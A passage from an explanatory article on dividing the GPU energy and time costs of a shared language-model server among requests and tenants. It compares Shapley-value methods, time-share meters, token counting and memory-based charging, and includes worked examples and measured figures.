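3. JCalib predicts the shares, and the server scales them to the window's measured energy.
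4. A request that spans several windows pays the sum of its charges.

The charges add up to the measured energy in every window, but nobody has tested the method on real arrival records. Each group in the experiments represents one window of complete requests. In practice, a window may contain only the middle of a long answer, whose prompt the server read earlier. A window's energy also depends on earlier windows, since a request that waited in one will still be running in a later one. The pattern of arrivals matters too. When the researchers trained the formula only on static batches and applied it to groups of 16 under continuous batching, the error was 0.369.

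### Who pays for idle power

JouleShare divides only the energy a GPU uses above its idle level. Luo and colleagues argue that no request should be charged for idle power, because it does not depend on which requests run. The same could be said of a set-up cost, which the Shapley value still divides among the users. If the operator would switch off or return a GPU that had no customers, idle power is a fixed cost that the customers might be expected to share.

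How the Shapley value divides the idle energy among requests depends on how long the operator would keep the GPU on if there were fewer of them. Suppose a GPU draws 100 watts when idle, and two requests start together and finish after 10 and 20 seconds. The idle energy over 20 seconds is 2,000 joules. If the GPU would stay on for the full 20 seconds to serve either request, each is assigned 1,000 joules. If it would stay on only while a request is running, the shorter request is assigned 500 joules and the longer one 1,500, as with two aircraft that need runways of different lengths. JouleShare assigns none of the idle energy to either request.

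The power a GPU draws with a model loaded but no work to do accounted for 28 and 61 per cent of its energy in two contrasting cases that Vellaisamy and colleagues examined. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, the GPU accounted for less than 60 per cent of the system's power, and the central processors drew about 340 watts at every load. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only the GPU.

For this reason, OpenCost, an open-source tool that tracks the cost of shared computing clusters, reports two figures. Nadler and Meijer, in *OpenCost 1.121.0*, call them usage-based cost, which covers only active work, and allocation-based cost, which includes idle capacity and matches the infrastructure bill. In their example, a model in use a quarter of the time costs 1 dollar per million tokens by the first measure and 4 dollars by the second. JouleShare's shares correspond to usage-based cost.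 They show which requests make the GPU work harder, but dividing the whole bill also requires a rule for the cost of idle capacity.

### Equal shares of time

In *Who Pays for the KV Cache?*, Urista (2026) compared several ways of charging the tenants of a shared server. In the main test, an H100 ran a 7-billion-parameter model for four simulated tenants. One, called search, sent prompts of 600 to 1,400 tokens containing retrieved text and received answers of 16 to 64 tokens. The others had longer answers or more balanced requests.

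Urista's time-share meter divides every 50 milliseconds equally among the requests in progress. The table compares it with token counting at four loads.

| Sessions started per second | Requests completed per second | Search's share by tokens | Search's share by time | GPU power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 16.5% | 4.8% | 469 W |
| 4 | 7.1 | 16.6% | 4.7% | 499 W |
| 8 | 13.4 | 17.2% | 4.7% | 547 W |
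| 16 | 26.9 | 18.9% | 5.3% | 660 W |

Token counting charged search 12 to 14 percentage points more of the bill. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because it comes from a single two-minute run at each load, with artificial traffic. The direction is more certain, because token counting charged search more in every ten-second window that Urista analysed.

The time-share meter splits each 50-millisecond period equally among the requests in progress. Urista calls it a heuristic and does not present it as a Shapley value, but its charges are the Shapley value if the cost of a group is the total time during which at least one of its requests is in progress. The meter left almost no time unallocated, because the server was working on at least one request in 97 to 100 per cent of the samples.

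This result assumes that each request's time in the batch is fixed, as Ana's three days were. On a real server, that time depends on the other requests. The typical time to write one token rose from 6.3 milliseconds at the lowest load to 12.2 at the highest. The meter counts all the time a request spent in the batch as time it needed, including delays caused by other requests.

The meter also counts each request as a user. If it counted each tenant as a user instead, and all four tenants always had a request in progress, each would pay a quarter of the bill, and search would pay about five times as much as it does now.

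### Three Shapley values for one batch

A small example shows how much the requests' shares depend on the cost function. Suppose every pass takes 6 milliseconds, and reading one long prompt adds 24. Request P has the long prompt and a one-word answer, which the model writes in the same pass. Request Q has a short prompt and an answer that takes ten passes. They start together, so the first pass takes 30 milliseconds and the other nine take 54, a total of 84. P's prompt fills 8 units of the cache and Q's fills 2.

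| Cost of a group | P alone | Q alone | Both | P's share | Q's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time if the server ran only that group | 30 | 60 | 84 | 27 (32%) | 57 (68%) |
| Recorded time with a member in progress | 30 | 84 | 84 | 15 (18%) | 69 (82%) |
| Peak cache memory | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 (80%) | 2 (20%) |

The shares in each row are the Shapley value for that row's cost function. The first row follows JouleShare's approach of replaying each group, with time in place of energy. The second is Urista's time-share meter. Q would finish in 60 milliseconds alone, but it was in progress for 84 because it had to wait while the GPU read P's prompt. The first two rows differ because in the second, that delay counts as part of Q's own need, so Q's share is 69, more than the 60 it would take alone.

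The cache stores an entry for every token, so charging by token count would give roughly the same charges as the last row. The axioms therefore rule out token counting only when the cost to be shared is something other than the number of tokens.

An operator can get the first row's result without replaying any groups by dividing each pass more carefully. *LLMVisor* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the duration of a pass as a fixed term plus terms that depend on each request's tokens, its cached context and the size of the batch. In the example, this division assigns 3 each to P and Q for the fixed part of the first pass, 24 to P for its prompt, and 54 to Q for the remaining passes, for totals of 27 and 57. This works as long as each request needs the same passes whichever other requests are in the batch.

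Jin and colleagues estimated how long decode passes take. On average across the models and hardware they tested, nine in ten estimates were within about 6 per cent of the measured time, compared with 21 per cent for a method based on token counts. These tests measured how accurately the method estimates the total time for a pass, not how well it divides that time among requests.

Measuring energy instead of time would probably raise the charge for long prompts further, because time doesn't reflect differences in power use. Vellaisamy and colleagues recorded an average of 559 watts while Llama-3.1-8B read prompts and wrote the first tokens, but only 273 watts over complete requests with 128-token answers.

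Arrival times also affect a request's Shapley value, even when the measured quantity is the same. In Luo and colleagues' group with the very long prompt, the smallest request had 36 prompt tokens and 38 output tokens. Its Shapley value was 30 joules in the static batch and 146 joules under continuous batching.

The bill can also be divided by memory use. In a simulation, Urista divided each block of the cache at each moment among the requests using it, which is again an equal split per period, applied to each block separately. Search's share of the bill was 16.7 per cent by tokens, 10.5 per cent by processing time and about 4.7 per cent by memory. But 83 per cent of the memory bill could not be attributed to any request, because operators provide enough cache for the busiest moments. On the H100 the cache was never more than 8.1 per cent full, although the GPU's utilisation reading, which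 measures the share of time it is busy, was 97 to 99 per cent.

Urista recommends choosing a meter explicitly and publishing it. The most defensible choice is the resource that determines what the operator pays. For an electricity bill, that is energy, including idle power. For a GPU rented by the hour, it is time, as long as the GPU has enough memory. If a full cache forces the operator to rent another GPU, the cost depends on peak memory, and requests with long prompts should be charged a much larger share than they would be under an energy or time meter.
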